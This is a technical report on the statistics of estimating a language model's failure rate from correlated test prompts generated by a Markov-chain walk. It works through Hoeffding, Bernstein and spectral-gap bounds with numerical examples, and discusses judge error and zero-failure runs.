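# Estimating a model's failure rate from a correlated walk over test prompts

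## The quantity to estimate and the ideas the method needs

To estimate how often a language model fails, an evaluator sends it a sample of prompts, and a judge (a person or a second program) marks each response as acceptable or as a failure. The share of failures in the sample is the estimate for all prompts of the same kind. An evaluation is one query and the judgement of its response. When the evaluator draws every prompt independently, textbook formulas give the error bars. Some testing tools instead produce each prompt by making a small change to the one before, which creates a walk through the space of prompts. Neighbouring prompts resemble each other, so their results tend to agree, and the textbook error bars are too narrow.

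A Markov chain is a random sequence whose next state depends only on the present state, by a rule that does not change over time. If the walk is a Markov chain, there are proven error bars that hold despite the correlation, under two conditions. The evaluator must have a bound on how slowly the correlation fades, and the walk's long-run distribution of prompts must be the one used to define the failure rate.

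### A rate over which prompts?

Let π be the target distribution, the distribution of prompts that the evaluator cares about, and let f(x) be the probability that the judge marks the model's response to prompt x as a failure. (A model's output usually involves random choices, so one prompt can pass today and fail tomorrow.) The failure rate p is the average of f over the target distribution:

p = Σ π(x) f(x)

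The formula depends on the model with its settings, the target distribution and the judge. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) concludes that a harm rate depends on the model and also on the procedure for eliciting failures, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

The target distribution is the easiest ingredient to leave unstated, but the failure rate p is undefined without it. Suppose a model fails on 10% of long prompts and 0.1% of short ones. If one prompt in twenty is long, p is about 0.6%. If half are long, p is about 5%. Even a test that finds no failures under one distribution puts no upper bound on the rate under another. As Kaur shows, all the failures may sit in a region that the test almost never samples and that users visit nearly all the time. Kaur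 also compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Ordinary queries are only part of what a deployed model receives, so this comparison measures one gap among several. A walk makes the problem worse because its rule for changing prompts determines the long-run distribution, and nobody may have chosen that distribution on purpose.

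The judge matters most when failures are rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the true criterion of failure from the judge that stands in for it. If α is the true rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR the share of good responses that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is on average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

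In one of their examples, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. When the true rate is low, false alarms can make up most of the measured rate. With a true rate of 0.1%, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good responses would report about 1.1% (illustrative figures), more than ten times the true rate. Error bars for sampling don't cover this error, because the judge's mistakes change the quantity being estimated, not how accurately it is sampled. Throughout, p means the failure rate as judged.

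Evaluators also have to fix how many tries each prompt gets. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt that fails with probability 0.01 on a single try fails at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98. They found published comparisons between a best-of-392 rate and a single-try rate. Here, one evaluation means one response.

### The baseline: independent prompts

With n independent draws from the target distribution, let p̂ be the observed share of failures. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance of a large error:

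Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to the error probability δ that the evaluator will tolerate, and solving for n, gives the sample size

n₀ = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of ±0.02 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05. Then ln 40 = 3.689, and dividing by 0.0008 gives 4,611.1, so the evaluator needs 4,612 evaluations. Halving the margin to ±0.01 quadruples the number to 18,445. Raising the confidence to 99% while keeping the margin at ±0.02 adds far fewer, for a total of 6,623.

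The formula holds for every p and n without approximation, and it is cautious because it allows for the worst case, a failure rate near one half. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a more familiar method. It treats the test questions as draws from a larger, unseen population (what this report calls a target distribution) and uses the interval p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). At a failure rate of 5%, this method reaches ±0.02 with about 457 evaluations. However, it relies on the central limit theorem, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it below a few hundred data points. It also fails when there are no observed failures, because the standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point.

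Safety tests often find zero failures. If the failure rate is p, then n independent evaluations all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an approximate upper bound on p, and call this the rule of three. Kaur reports that the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 0.57% for no failures in 520 prompts and 0.14% for none in 2,100. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an upper bound of 0.00053% for models that never failed on a type of question. By the rule of three, a bound that small requires more than half a million evaluations without a failure.

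### What correlation takes away

Hoeffding's inequality and the rule of three both assume independence. The twelve evaluations in the following invented run are not independent, because the evaluator wrote four prompts and then two slight variants of each.

| Prompts | Results (1 = failure) |
|---|---|
| Convert 12 miles to kilometres; 13 miles; 14 miles | 0, 0, 0 |
| Count the days from 3 March to 9 April; to 10 April; to 11 April | 1, 1, 1 |
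| Spell "necessary" backwards; "accessory"; "successor" | 0, 0, 0 |
| List the primes below 30; below 32; below 34 | 0, 0, 0 |

The estimate is 3/12, or 0.25. With n = 12, the standard error is 0.125. But the second and third prompts in each row only repeated the result of the first. If that holds in general, the run contains four independent results, and the standard error is 0.217. The repetition doesn't make the estimate worse, but it makes the evaluator think the estimate is more precise than it is. The problem is worse when there are no failures. If 300 evaluations consist of ten prompts with thirty near-copies each, and all of them pass, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1%, while ten independent passes only put it below 26%.

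Real test sets lie between full repetition and independence. Survey statisticians describe the position with the effective sample size, the number of independent evaluations that would give the same variance. For groups of m prompts in which any two results have correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Even a modest ρ can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Kaur calculates that groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 reduce it to about 29% of the nominal size. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped the prompts of four adversarial test sets by similarity of meaning and found that the usual methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. Because the standard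 error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the naive calculation overcounts the independent samples about ninefold.

If every pair in a group has the same correlation ρ, adding members soon adds little, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an extreme case in which models rated the same item ten times and the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For one model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

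A walk need not hit such a ceiling. Its hundredth prompt may have little in common with its first, so the correlation between two results can fall as the number of steps between them grows, and a longer walk can keep adding information. It is hard to determine how much. Kaur takes the strict view that a tester who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial, while the naive view counts a hundred trials. Markov-chain theory can justify a number in between, based on a single quantity that a small example illustrates.

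### The sticky walk

The walk starts from a prompt drawn from the target distribution π. At each step, it keeps the current prompt with probability λ and otherwise draws a new one from π. Golowich (2022), in *A New Berry-Esseen Theorem for Expander Walks*, calls this the sticky walk and credits Guruswami and Kumar with introducing a version that has two equally likely states. No evaluator would use it in practice, because most of its steps repeat the same prompt. It simplifies a walk that makes small changes to the prompt by replacing each small change with no change, so every concept below can be worked out in one line of arithmetic.

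The sticky walk is a Markov chain because the next prompt depends only on the current prompt and a coin toss. If the walk lowered λ after each failure, it would not be a Markov chain, because the next prompt would also depend on earlier failures.

This example assumes that each prompt gets the same verdict every time, and uses the illustrative values λ = 0.9 and p = 0.1. After a failing prompt, the next prompt also fails with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, because the walk either stays put or draws afresh and happens to land on a failure. After a passing prompt, the next one fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Failures therefore come in streaks of about eleven on average, separated by about a hundred passes.

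A stationary distribution is one that a step of the chain leaves unchanged. Here it is 10% failing and 90% passing. After one step the failing share is 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01, which is again 0.1. The same holds over the full set of prompts, because a prompt with distribution π still has distribution π after it is kept or replaced by a fresh draw from π. The sticky walk therefore has the target as its stationary distribution by construction, which is not automatic for other walks.

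A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from state i to state j as often as from j to i, so the walk has the same statistics forwards and backwards. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, write this condition as π(i)P(i, j) = π(j)P(j, i), where P(i, j) is the probability of a step from i to j. In the example, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of all steps go from pass to fail, and 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 go from fail to pass.

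An eigenvalue measures the fraction of a deviation from the long-run average that remains after one step. On a failing prompt the chance of failure is 1, which is 0.9 above the long-run average of 0.1. One step later it is 0.91, or 0.81 above the average. On a passing prompt the chance goes from 0 to 0.01, so the deviation goes from −0.1 to −0.09. Both deviations are multiplied by 0.9. For any quantity h that depends on the prompt, the expected value one step after prompt x is λh(x) + (1 − λ) times the long-run average of h, so every deviation is multiplied by λ. The long-run average does not shrink, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1. *A local central limit theorem for random walks on expander graphs* (Chiclana and Peres, 2022) accordingly lists the eigenvalues of the two-state sticky walk as 1 and its stickiness.

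Most chains have many eigenvalues. For example, a walk that rewords prompts might change their tone within a few steps but keep their topic for thousands. The "second eigenvalue" of any chain, written λ, corresponds to the feature that changes most slowly. It is the largest factor by which one step can preserve a deviation. For a reversible chain, all eigenvalues are real numbers between −1 and 1. An eigenvalue close to −1 means that the chain flips back and forth between two halves of its space. This also preserves information about where the chain was, so Hsu and colleagues pick the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value.

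The spectral gap is 1 − λ. In the sticky walk, it is the probability of a fresh draw at each step, here 0.1. Its inverse, the relaxation time, is the average number of steps until a fresh draw, here ten. When λ = 0, every prompt is a fresh draw and the walk is independent sampling.

The mixing time answers a slightly different question: how long until the starting point no longer matters much? By the definition in Hsu and colleagues, it is the number of steps after which, from any start, the probability of every event lies within 1/4 of its stationary value. In the two-state example that takes 13 steps. The gap and the mixing time bound each other,

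(1/gap − 1) ln 2 ≤ mixing time ≤ (1/gap) ln(4/π_min)

where π_min is the stationary probability of the rarest state. For the example the limits are 6.2 and 36.9. They drift apart as the number of states grows. A sticky walk over a million equally likely prompts still mixes in 14 steps, while the upper limit rises to 152. An evaluator who knows the gap therefore does better to use it directly than to go through the mixing time.

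The lag-k autocorrelation is the correlation between results k steps apart. In the sticky walk, the probability of making no fresh draw in those k steps is λᵏ, and in that case the two results are identical. Otherwise the walk has made at least one fresh draw, and the results are independent. The covariance is therefore λᵏ times the variance p(1 − p), so the lag-k autocorrelation is λᵏ, whatever the failure rate.

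| λ | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

If the model's responses are random and the evaluator queries the model anew at every step, the correlation is lower. Miller splits the variance of a score into differences between questions and chance in the answers. Only the first part is correlated across steps, so the autocorrelation becomes λᵏ times the share of variance that lies between prompts. If all prompts are equally likely to fail, even a walk with λ near 1 gives independent results. An evaluator rarely knows that share in advance, so λᵏ is the safe figure to use.

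In *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, Kachaiev (2026) describes the sticky walk as the "laziest" chain with a given λ and derives the error bars for all other chains with that λ by comparing them with the sticky walk.

### Walks that save random bits

Much of the theory of error bars for walks grew out of a computer science problem about saving random bits rather than samples. Some algorithms make random choices and give a wrong answer with probability, say, 0.1. Running such an algorithm many times and taking the majority answer reduces the error, but every run uses fresh random bits. The lecture notes *Randomness Efficient Error Reduction Using Expanders* (Kopparty, Attali and Zhang, 2018) describe the aim as reaching the same reliability with fewer random bits than repeated independent runs would need.

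The device is an expander graph, which Hązła and Holenstein (2018), in *Upper Tail Estimates with Combinatorial Proofs*, define as a network in which every vertex has the same number d of neighbours and the random walk along the edges has a second eigenvalue of at most λ in absolute value. Each of the N vertices stands for one possible string of coin tosses. The walk starts at a random vertex, which takes log₂ N bits to choose, and each further step picks one of d neighbours, which takes log₂ d bits. Since d stays fixed however large the graph is, a walk of k vertices needs about log N + O(k) bits, while k independent choices would need k log N. For example, with illustrative values of N = 2¹⁰⁰, d = 16 and k = 1,000, the walk needs 4,096 bits instead of 100,000.

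In 1987, Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi gave an early answer to how much reliability is lost because the steps of a walk are correlated. In the form that Hązła and Holenstein quote, if a fraction μ of the vertices is bad, a walk of ℓ steps visits only bad vertices with probability at most (μ + λ)^ℓ. For independent choices, the probability is μ^ℓ. If μ and λ are both 0.1, independent sampling needs six draws to bring that probability down to one in a million, and the walk needs at most nine steps. Gillman later proved the first Hoeffding-type bound for such walks, which limits how far the number of visits to a set can stray from its expected value. Sen (2025), in *Matrix Chernoff concentration bounds for multipartite soft covering and expander walks*, still gives the saving in randomness as the reason these bounds found applications.

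Researchers in this area were not trying to use fewer samples than independent sampling does, and they had little to gain by trying. Goldreich's *A Sample of Samplers* surveys methods for estimating the average of an unknown function and presents a lower bound that covers all of them, including walks. A method that has to work for every function needs at least ln(1/O(δ))/(4ε²) queries, which for small δ is about half of n₀. Independent sampling is thus optimal up to a constant factor in its number of samples, and Goldreich objects only that it is "extremely wasteful in its usage of randomness". Someone evaluating a language model has little need to save random bits, which are easy to generate, but each evaluation requires a query and a judgement. A walk is therefore worth using only if it saves something other than randomness, for instance if changing a prompt takes much less work than obtaining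 a new one.

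## How many evaluations a known spectral gap requires

Suppose that an evaluator has a walk whose stationary distribution is the target distribution π, draws the first prompt from π, and knows the second eigenvalue λ. After n evaluations along the walk, the share of failures p̂ satisfies

Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε² (1 − λ)/(1 + λ))

The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so a two-sided margin puts a factor of 2 in front, as it does for independent prompts. With λ = 0 this is Hoeffding's inequality. For any other λ, the only change is the factor (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) in the exponent. Its inverse, τ = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), is the correlation penalty. For the same margin and confidence, the walk needs τ times as many evaluations as independent prompts do:

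n = τ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

| λ | Penalty τ | ±0.02 at 95% | ±0.02 at 99% | ±0.01 at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,612 | 6,623 | 18,445 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 13,834 | 19,869 | 55,334 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 87,611 | 125,836 | 350,444 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 179,833 | 258,293 | 719,332 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 917,609 | 1,317,957 | 3,670,436 |

For a slow walk, τ is close to 2/(1 − λ), so halving the spectral gap 1 − λ roughly doubles the number of evaluations. At λ = 0.99, τ is about 200, and a margin that requires about 4,600 evaluations with independent prompts requires about 918,000 with the walk.

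The theorem concerns the average of f, the probability of failure at each prompt, but the same bound holds for the average of the 0 or 1 verdicts that the evaluator sees. The pairs of prompt and verdict also form a Markov chain. The next pair depends on the current one only through the prompt, so the second eigenvalue of this larger chain is at most λ. *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods* (Paulin, 2012) uses the same construction for hidden Markov chains, where an observer sees only a noisy signal of each state.

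Gillman proved an earlier version of this bound in 1993, with loose constants, for reversible chains with finitely many states. León and Perron (2004), in *Optimal Hoeffding bounds for discrete reversible Markov chains*, found the sharp version for the same class by showing that a two-state sticky walk is the worst case. Miasojedow (2012), in *Hoeffding's Inequalities for Geometrically Ergodic Markov Chains on General State Space*, generalized the bound to infinite state spaces and non-reversible chains. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, then extended it to functions f that change from step to step.

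Fan and colleagues also let the rule for changing prompts vary over time, as long as every rule leaves π unchanged and has a second eigenvalue of at most λ. An evaluator could therefore switch between several rules on a schedule fixed in advance, provided each rule meets these conditions by itself. A rule that rewords prompts but never changes their topic has a second eigenvalue of 1, because it can't reach prompts on other topics, and this bound no longer applies if the schedule includes even one such rule.

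Constant factors matter here because each evaluation requires a query and a judgement. Kachaiev compares the sharp bound with one that Rao proved in 2019 by a different short argument, and finds that Rao's exponent is smaller by a factor of 32e/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.9 that factor is about 46, so Rao's bound would require about four million evaluations where the sharp bound requires 87,611.

An evaluator will rarely know λ exactly. Kachaiev points out that the theorem still holds if any larger number below 1 replaces λ, so a proved upper bound is enough. An evaluator who can prove only λ ≤ 0.95 when the true value is 0.9 needs 179,833 evaluations instead of 87,611, but the interval is still valid. Guessing too low is worse. If the evaluator assumes 0.8, the formula gives 41,500 evaluations, and for a true value of 0.9 the theorem then guarantees only that the error probability is at most 35%,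 instead of 5%. Whether the evaluator can get a trustworthy value of λ from the run itself is a separate problem.

### Where the penalty comes from

Kachaiev's proof, from September 2026, is short enough to follow in outline. Let S be the number of failures in n evaluations. For any θ > 0,

Pr(S ≥ n(p + ε)) ≤ exp(−θn(p + ε)) · E[exp(θS)]

Proofs of such inequalities usually begin this way. With independent prompts, the expectation on the right splits into a product of n equal factors, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by exp(θp + θ²/8). On a walk, the expectation doesn't split because a failure on one prompt changes the chance of a failure on the next.

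Kachaiev recovers a product by comparing the chain with the sticky walk. Both preserve averages. A step of the sticky walk, written Q, multiplies every deviation by exactly λ, and a step of the chain by at most λ. It follows that a step P of the original chain factors as

P = Q^½ K Q^½

where K is an operation that never increases the size of a function. The proof replaces each K by its largest possible effect, which is 1. Everything particular to the chain drops out, and what remains is a product of n factors that involve only the sticky walk and f.

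The remaining task is to show that each factor is at most exp(θp + τθ²/8). Kachaiev proves that a number r is an upper bound for the factor if

(1 − λ) · Σ π(x) e^{θf(x)} / (r − λe^{θf(x)}) ≤ 1

For a fixed p, the sum on the left is largest when f takes only the values 0 and 1, because the fraction is a convex function of f. So the worst case is a model that always fails on some prompts and never on the others. This reduces the condition to an inequality between ordinary numbers, which follows from Hoeffding's original lemma for a biased coin. The coin's bias is closer to one half than p is, by a factor of τ, and this is where the correlation penalty enters the proof.

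Multiplying the n factors gives exp(−θnε + nτθ²/8). Setting θ = 4ε/τ minimizes this expression and gives exp(−2nε²/τ), the bound at the start of this section.

No smaller penalty would be valid for all chains with a given λ. In the sticky walk, results k steps apart have correlation λᵏ, so over a long run the variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/n multiplied by

1 + 2(λ + λ² + λ³ + …) = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ)

At p = ½ this variance equals the variance that the Hoeffding bound allows for. Fan and colleagues use this example to show that the constant is the smallest possible, since a bound of the same form with a smaller constant would imply a smaller variance than the walk has. *Concentration from Product Moments via an Additional Element of Randomness* (2026) also describes the dependence on the spectral gap as asymptotically optimal, even for simple reversible chains.

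The bound is optimal for the worst case, but an evaluator's walk may be far from that case in two ways. First, failures may have little to do with the feature that changes most slowly. If they depend on a prompt's tone and not on its slow-changing topic, p̂ is much more accurate than the bound implies. An evaluator who knows only λ can't tell which feature matters, and so has to plan for the slowest. Second, p may be far from one half, in which case better bounds exist.

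### When failures are rare

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that results lie between 0 and 1. A verdict that is a failure one time in a hundred has a variance of 0.0099, against 0.25 at p = ½, and Bernstein's inequality takes advantage of the difference. Jiang, Sun and Fan (2018), in *Bernstein's Inequality for General Markov Chains*, proved a version for stationary chains. With σ² = p(1 − p), and c the largest possible distance between a single result and p,

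Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nε² / (2(A₁σ² + A₂cε)))

Here A₁ is again τ, and A₂ is 5/(1 − λ) for a correlated walk and 1/3 for independent prompts. *Markov Chain Convergence in Kernel-Induced Geometry* (2026) restates the bound for stationary and non-stationary starts, as a tool for proving learning guarantees.

For example, suppose the true failure rate is 1%, with a one-sided margin of half a percentage point, 95% confidence and λ = 0.9. Then A₁σ² is 19 × 0.0099 = 0.188, and A₂cε is 50 × 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.248. The bound requires about 104,000 evaluations, compared with 1.14 million for Hoeffding's.

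That is a large reduction, but the walk now compares worse with independent sampling than before. Bernstein's inequality for independent prompts requires only 2,770 evaluations, so the walk needs almost 38 times as many, up from 19 times. The ratio rose because of A₂, which contributes more than half of the total in this example. Jiang and colleagues show that their variance term is optimal, but they don't claim that A₂ is. Even for a λ barely above zero, the formula requires about 8,300 evaluations, three times the independent figure.

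Knowing more about the correlation helps only to a limited extent. For reversible chains, Paulin proves a Bernstein bound that uses the actual long-run variance of the results instead of the worst-case variance. If failures in the example were so weakly correlated that this variance was only twice its value for independent results, the bound would still require about 66,000 evaluations, because its second term depends only on the gap.

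For verdicts of pass and fail, an older and longer formula does better. Miasojedow's theorem contains it, in the line before the simpler Hoeffding form, and its exponent comes from the two-state sticky walk directly. Writing q for 1 − p,

Pr(p̂ ≥ p + ε) ≤ [(p + qλ)/(1 − 2(q − ε)/(1 + √Δ))]^{n(p+ε)} × [(q + pλ)/(1 − 2(p + ε)/(1 + √Δ))]^{n(q−ε)}

where Δ = 1 + 4λ(p + ε)(q − ε)/(pq(1 − λ)²). It looks forbidding, but a spreadsheet can evaluate it. León and Perron note that, for the sticky walk with results of 0 and 1, no bound can have a better exponential rate.

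| Bound (p = 0.01, ε = 0.005, one-sided 95%) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 59,900 | 1,138,000 |
| Bernstein, Jiang and colleagues | 2,770 | 104,000 |
| Two-state formula, Miasojedow | 2,740 | 55,600 |

With the two-state formula, the walk needs about 20 times as many evaluations as independent prompts would, close to the penalty of 19. The Bernstein bound has little advantage here, except that its formula is easier to read and rearrange.

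The table covers the risk of overestimating p. Underestimating p is usually the more serious error in a safety test, but the risk of it is smaller here. Applying the formula to passes instead of failures shows that about 33,000 evaluations at λ = 0.9 are enough to limit to 5% the chance that a true rate of 1% shows up as 0.5% or less. The evaluator can use this result without knowing p in advance. If the failure share after those evaluations is 0.5%, the evaluator can exclude every rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence, because any such rate would produce a share that low with a probability of at most 5%.

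### A run with no failures

When every response in a run passes, the evaluator needs the probability that a walk avoids failing prompts for n steps. Hązła and Holenstein quote the bound (μ + λ)ⁿ on the probability of staying inside a set, but it doesn't help here because the set consists of the passing prompts. Their share μ might be 0.99, and with λ = 0.9 the bound exceeds 1.

A sharper form appears in *Analyzing Ta-Shma's Code via the Expander Mixing Lemma* (2022), whose bound for a set of share ρ is ρ(ρ + λ(1 − ρ))ⁿ⁻¹. Substituting ρ = 1 − p gives

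Pr(no failure in n) ≤ (1 − p)(1 − p(1 − λ))ⁿ⁻¹

The expression can be derived from the sticky walk. The first prompt passes with probability 1 − p. After a pass, the next prompt fails only if the walk makes a fresh draw, with probability 1 − λ, and the draw lands on a failing prompt, with probability p. Each later step therefore contributes a factor of 1 − p(1 − λ), and the bound is an equality for the sticky walk. The lemma covers walks on expander graphs, but Kachaiev's comparison extends it to every stationary chain with the same λ. The comparison works for any weights between 0 and 1, so the bound also holds for random responses if the evaluator weights each prompt by its chance of passing.

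Dropping the first factor and setting the rest equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about

3 / ((1 − λ)n)

This is the rule of three with n(1 − λ) in place of n. At λ = 0.9, 300 passes in a row show only that p is below about 10%, whereas 300 independent passes would show that it is below 1%. To exclude a rate of 1% at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 299 passes in a row with independent prompts, 597 at λ = 0.5, 2,986 at λ = 0.9 and 29,857 at λ = 0.99.

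At λ = 0.9 the penalty is therefore about 10 for a run without failures and 19 for a margin around an estimate. *A Sharp Tail Bound for the Expander Random Sampler* (2017) describes the sticky walk in a way that explains the difference. When failing prompts are rare and the run is long, the number of fresh draws that land on a failing prompt follows a Poisson distribution with mean n(1 − λ)p, and the walk stays on each one for a random number of steps, 1/(1 − λ) on average. A run has no failures if none of its fresh draws lands on a failing prompt. There are about n(1 − λ) fresh draws, so the penalty is 1/(1 − λ). The failure count also depends on how long each streak lasts, and the large variation in streak length nearly doubles the penalty.

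### The first prompt

All of these bounds assume that the walk starts from a draw from π. Testing tools more often start from a seed that someone has chosen. Fan and colleagues show that the Hoeffding bound still holds for another starting distribution ν if one multiplies its right-hand side by the largest value of ν(x)/π(x). For a single fixed prompt x₀ that factor is 1/π(x₀), and the number of evaluations becomes

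n = τ ln(2/(δπ(x₀))) / (2ε²)

Any particular piece of text has a tiny probability. A prompt of twenty words, each with a one-in-ten chance given the words before it, has probability 10⁻²⁰. With that prompt as the seed, the number of evaluations required for ±0.02 at λ = 0.9 rises from 87,611 to about 1.18 million. The number stays finite because it depends on the logarithm of the seed's probability, but more than nine tenths of the evaluations are now needed only to guard against an unlucky seed.

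Paulin offers a far cheaper remedy, which is to let the walk run for a while before counting. For a reversible chain, the distribution of the prompt after t steps differs from π, in the probability of any event, by at most

½ λᵗ √(1/π(x₀) − 1)

The evaluator adds this difference to the error probability of the stationary bound. With λ = 0.9 and the same seed, 278 steps bring it down to 0.001. That leaves 0.049 for the Hoeffding bound, which raises the number of evaluations from 87,611 to 88,091. The 278 discarded prompts need no queries to the tested model, because the walk only has to generate them. A seed of probability 10⁻⁴⁰ would need 497 such steps. The correction holds for any seed with a proved lower bound on its probability under π, including one the evaluator picked because the model fails on it.

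The simplest solution is to draw the first prompt independently from the target distribution. The walk is then stationary from the start, so no correction applies. Drawing one prompt this way may be feasible even when drawing thousands is not.

### Walks that are not reversible, and bounds from mixing times

For a reversible chain, λ can be the second largest eigenvalue, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative, so eigenvalues near −1 do not weaken the bound. Paulin gives the example of a two-state chain that switches at every step and so spends almost exactly half its time in each state. But León and Perron report numerical evidence that the bound fails for negative λ, so an evaluator cannot use the bound to claim better accuracy than independent prompts would give.

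If a chain is not reversible, its eigenvalues may be complex, and λ is then defined as the largest factor by which one step can multiply the root-mean-square size of a deviation. This λ can be a poor guide to how quickly successive prompts become independent. For example, each prompt might contain two worked examples, with every step dropping the older example and adding a new one at random. Prompts two steps apart are then independent. However, one step moves the newer example into the older position unchanged, so a feature of the older example turns into the same feature of the newer one without shrinking. Hence λ = 1, and the Hoeffding bound gives no information.

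Paulin analyses a chain with this structure, made of pairs of successive coin tosses, and introduces the pseudo spectral gap to deal with it. The recipe is to take k steps of the chain combined with k steps of its time reversal, which together form a reversible chain, find the spectral gap of that chain, and divide by k. The pseudo spectral gap γ is the largest value over all k. For fair coin tosses, k = 1 gives zero and k = 2 gives ½, so γ = 0.5. Paulin's Bernstein bound for such chains is

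Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−n²ε²γ / (8(n + 1/γ)σ² + 20nεc))

In the rare-failure example (p = 0.01, ε = 0.005, one-sided 95%), the bound requires about 42,700 evaluations when the pseudo gap is 0.5. Its constants, 8 and 20, are large because it must hold for every walk with that pseudo gap. In this walk, prompts two steps apart are independent, so evaluating only every second prompt would take 2,770 evaluations.

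For a walk that isn't reversible, the evaluator shouldn't rest an interval on the second theorems of Fan and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues until someone repairs a possible hole in the proof. These theorems replace the absolute gap with the gap of the average of the chain and its time reversal. For the chain of coin tosses that gap is also 0.5, and the Bernstein version would require only about 19,000 evaluations. Huang and Li (2024) found the possible hole in *Bernstein-Type Inequalities for Markov Chains and Markov Processes*. A key step relies on an inequality that Pearcy proved for complex-valued functions, but the argument around it uses real-valued ones, for which the inequality can fail. The theorem may still be true. Older results already cover reversible chains, and Kachaiev's new proof confirms the version with the absolute gap.

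Huang and Li propose a bound based on the smallest relative change that one step can make to a deviation. This quantity is positive for every finite chain that can reach all its states, so the bound is never vacuous for such chains. It requires many evaluations when failures are rare. The coin-toss chain in the same example needs about 436,000, and a reversible walk with λ = 0.9 needs 1.23 million, which is more than the Hoeffding bound requires.

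Sometimes the evaluator can bound a chain's mixing time but not its spectral gap. Chung, Lam and colleagues (2012), in *Chernoff-Hoeffding Bounds for Markov Chains*, proved the first bound that depends on the mixing time alone. Their exponent is ε²n/(72pT) for errors no larger than p, where T is the number of steps after which every event has a probability within 1/8 of its stationary value. They show that a chain can mix fast and still have λ = 1, so their bound can apply where the spectral bound gives no guarantee. It is weaker than the spectral bound on expander graphs, whose gap stays constant while the mixing time grows with the logarithm of the number of vertices. It also has an unspecified constant in front, so it can't be used to compute an interval. Even if that constant were 1, the rare-failure example would take about 1.7 million evaluations on a sticky walk with λ = 0.9, for which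 T is 20.

Paulin's inequality for mixing times, which has explicit constants, replaces τ in the Hoeffding formula with nine times the mixing time. The sticky walk with λ = 0.9 over a million prompts has a mixing time of 14 steps, so a margin of ±0.02 at 95% would take about 581,000 evaluations. If the chain is reversible, a mixing time of 14 steps also implies that the gap is at least 0.047. The ordinary Hoeffding formula works with any proved upper bound on λ, so it then gives about 191,000 evaluations, a little over twice the number the exact gap would have required.

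## When a walk costs less than independent prompts

For the same margin and confidence, a spectral-gap bound requires at least as many evaluations as independent sampling from the same target distribution. Fan and colleagues replace a negative second-largest eigenvalue with 0, so the correlation penalty τ never falls below 1. Jiang and colleagues make the same replacement in their Bernstein bound, which gives its two coefficients the values they have for independent prompts.

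A walk can therefore save evaluations only when compared with a more cautious treatment of correlation, such as Paulin's mixing-time bound or Kaur's strict rule, under which no single walk would ever be long enough. If a walk has an advantage over independent prompts, it is that changing an existing prompt may take far fewer resources than obtaining a new one.

### The variance, eigenvalue by eigenvalue

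The bounds have to hold for any pattern of failures. How accurate p̂ really is depends on the pattern that the tested model has.

Take a reversible chain on N prompts, and suppose that each prompt always gets the same verdict. The chain has N eigenvectors. Each is a pattern of values over the prompts that one step multiplies by a constant factor, its eigenvalue λᵢ. The first pattern is constant and has eigenvalue 1. The deviation of f from its average p is a sum of the other patterns with coefficients aᵢ, and aᵢ² is the part of the variance p(1 − p) that lies along pattern i. After k steps pattern i has shrunk by λᵢᵏ, so the covariance of two results k steps apart is the sum of aᵢ²λᵢᵏ. Adding these covariances over all lags produces the same geometric series as for the sticky walk, once for each pattern. Over a long run,

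variance of p̂ ≈ (1/n) Σ aᵢ² (1 + λᵢ)/(1 − λᵢ), summed over i = 2, …, N

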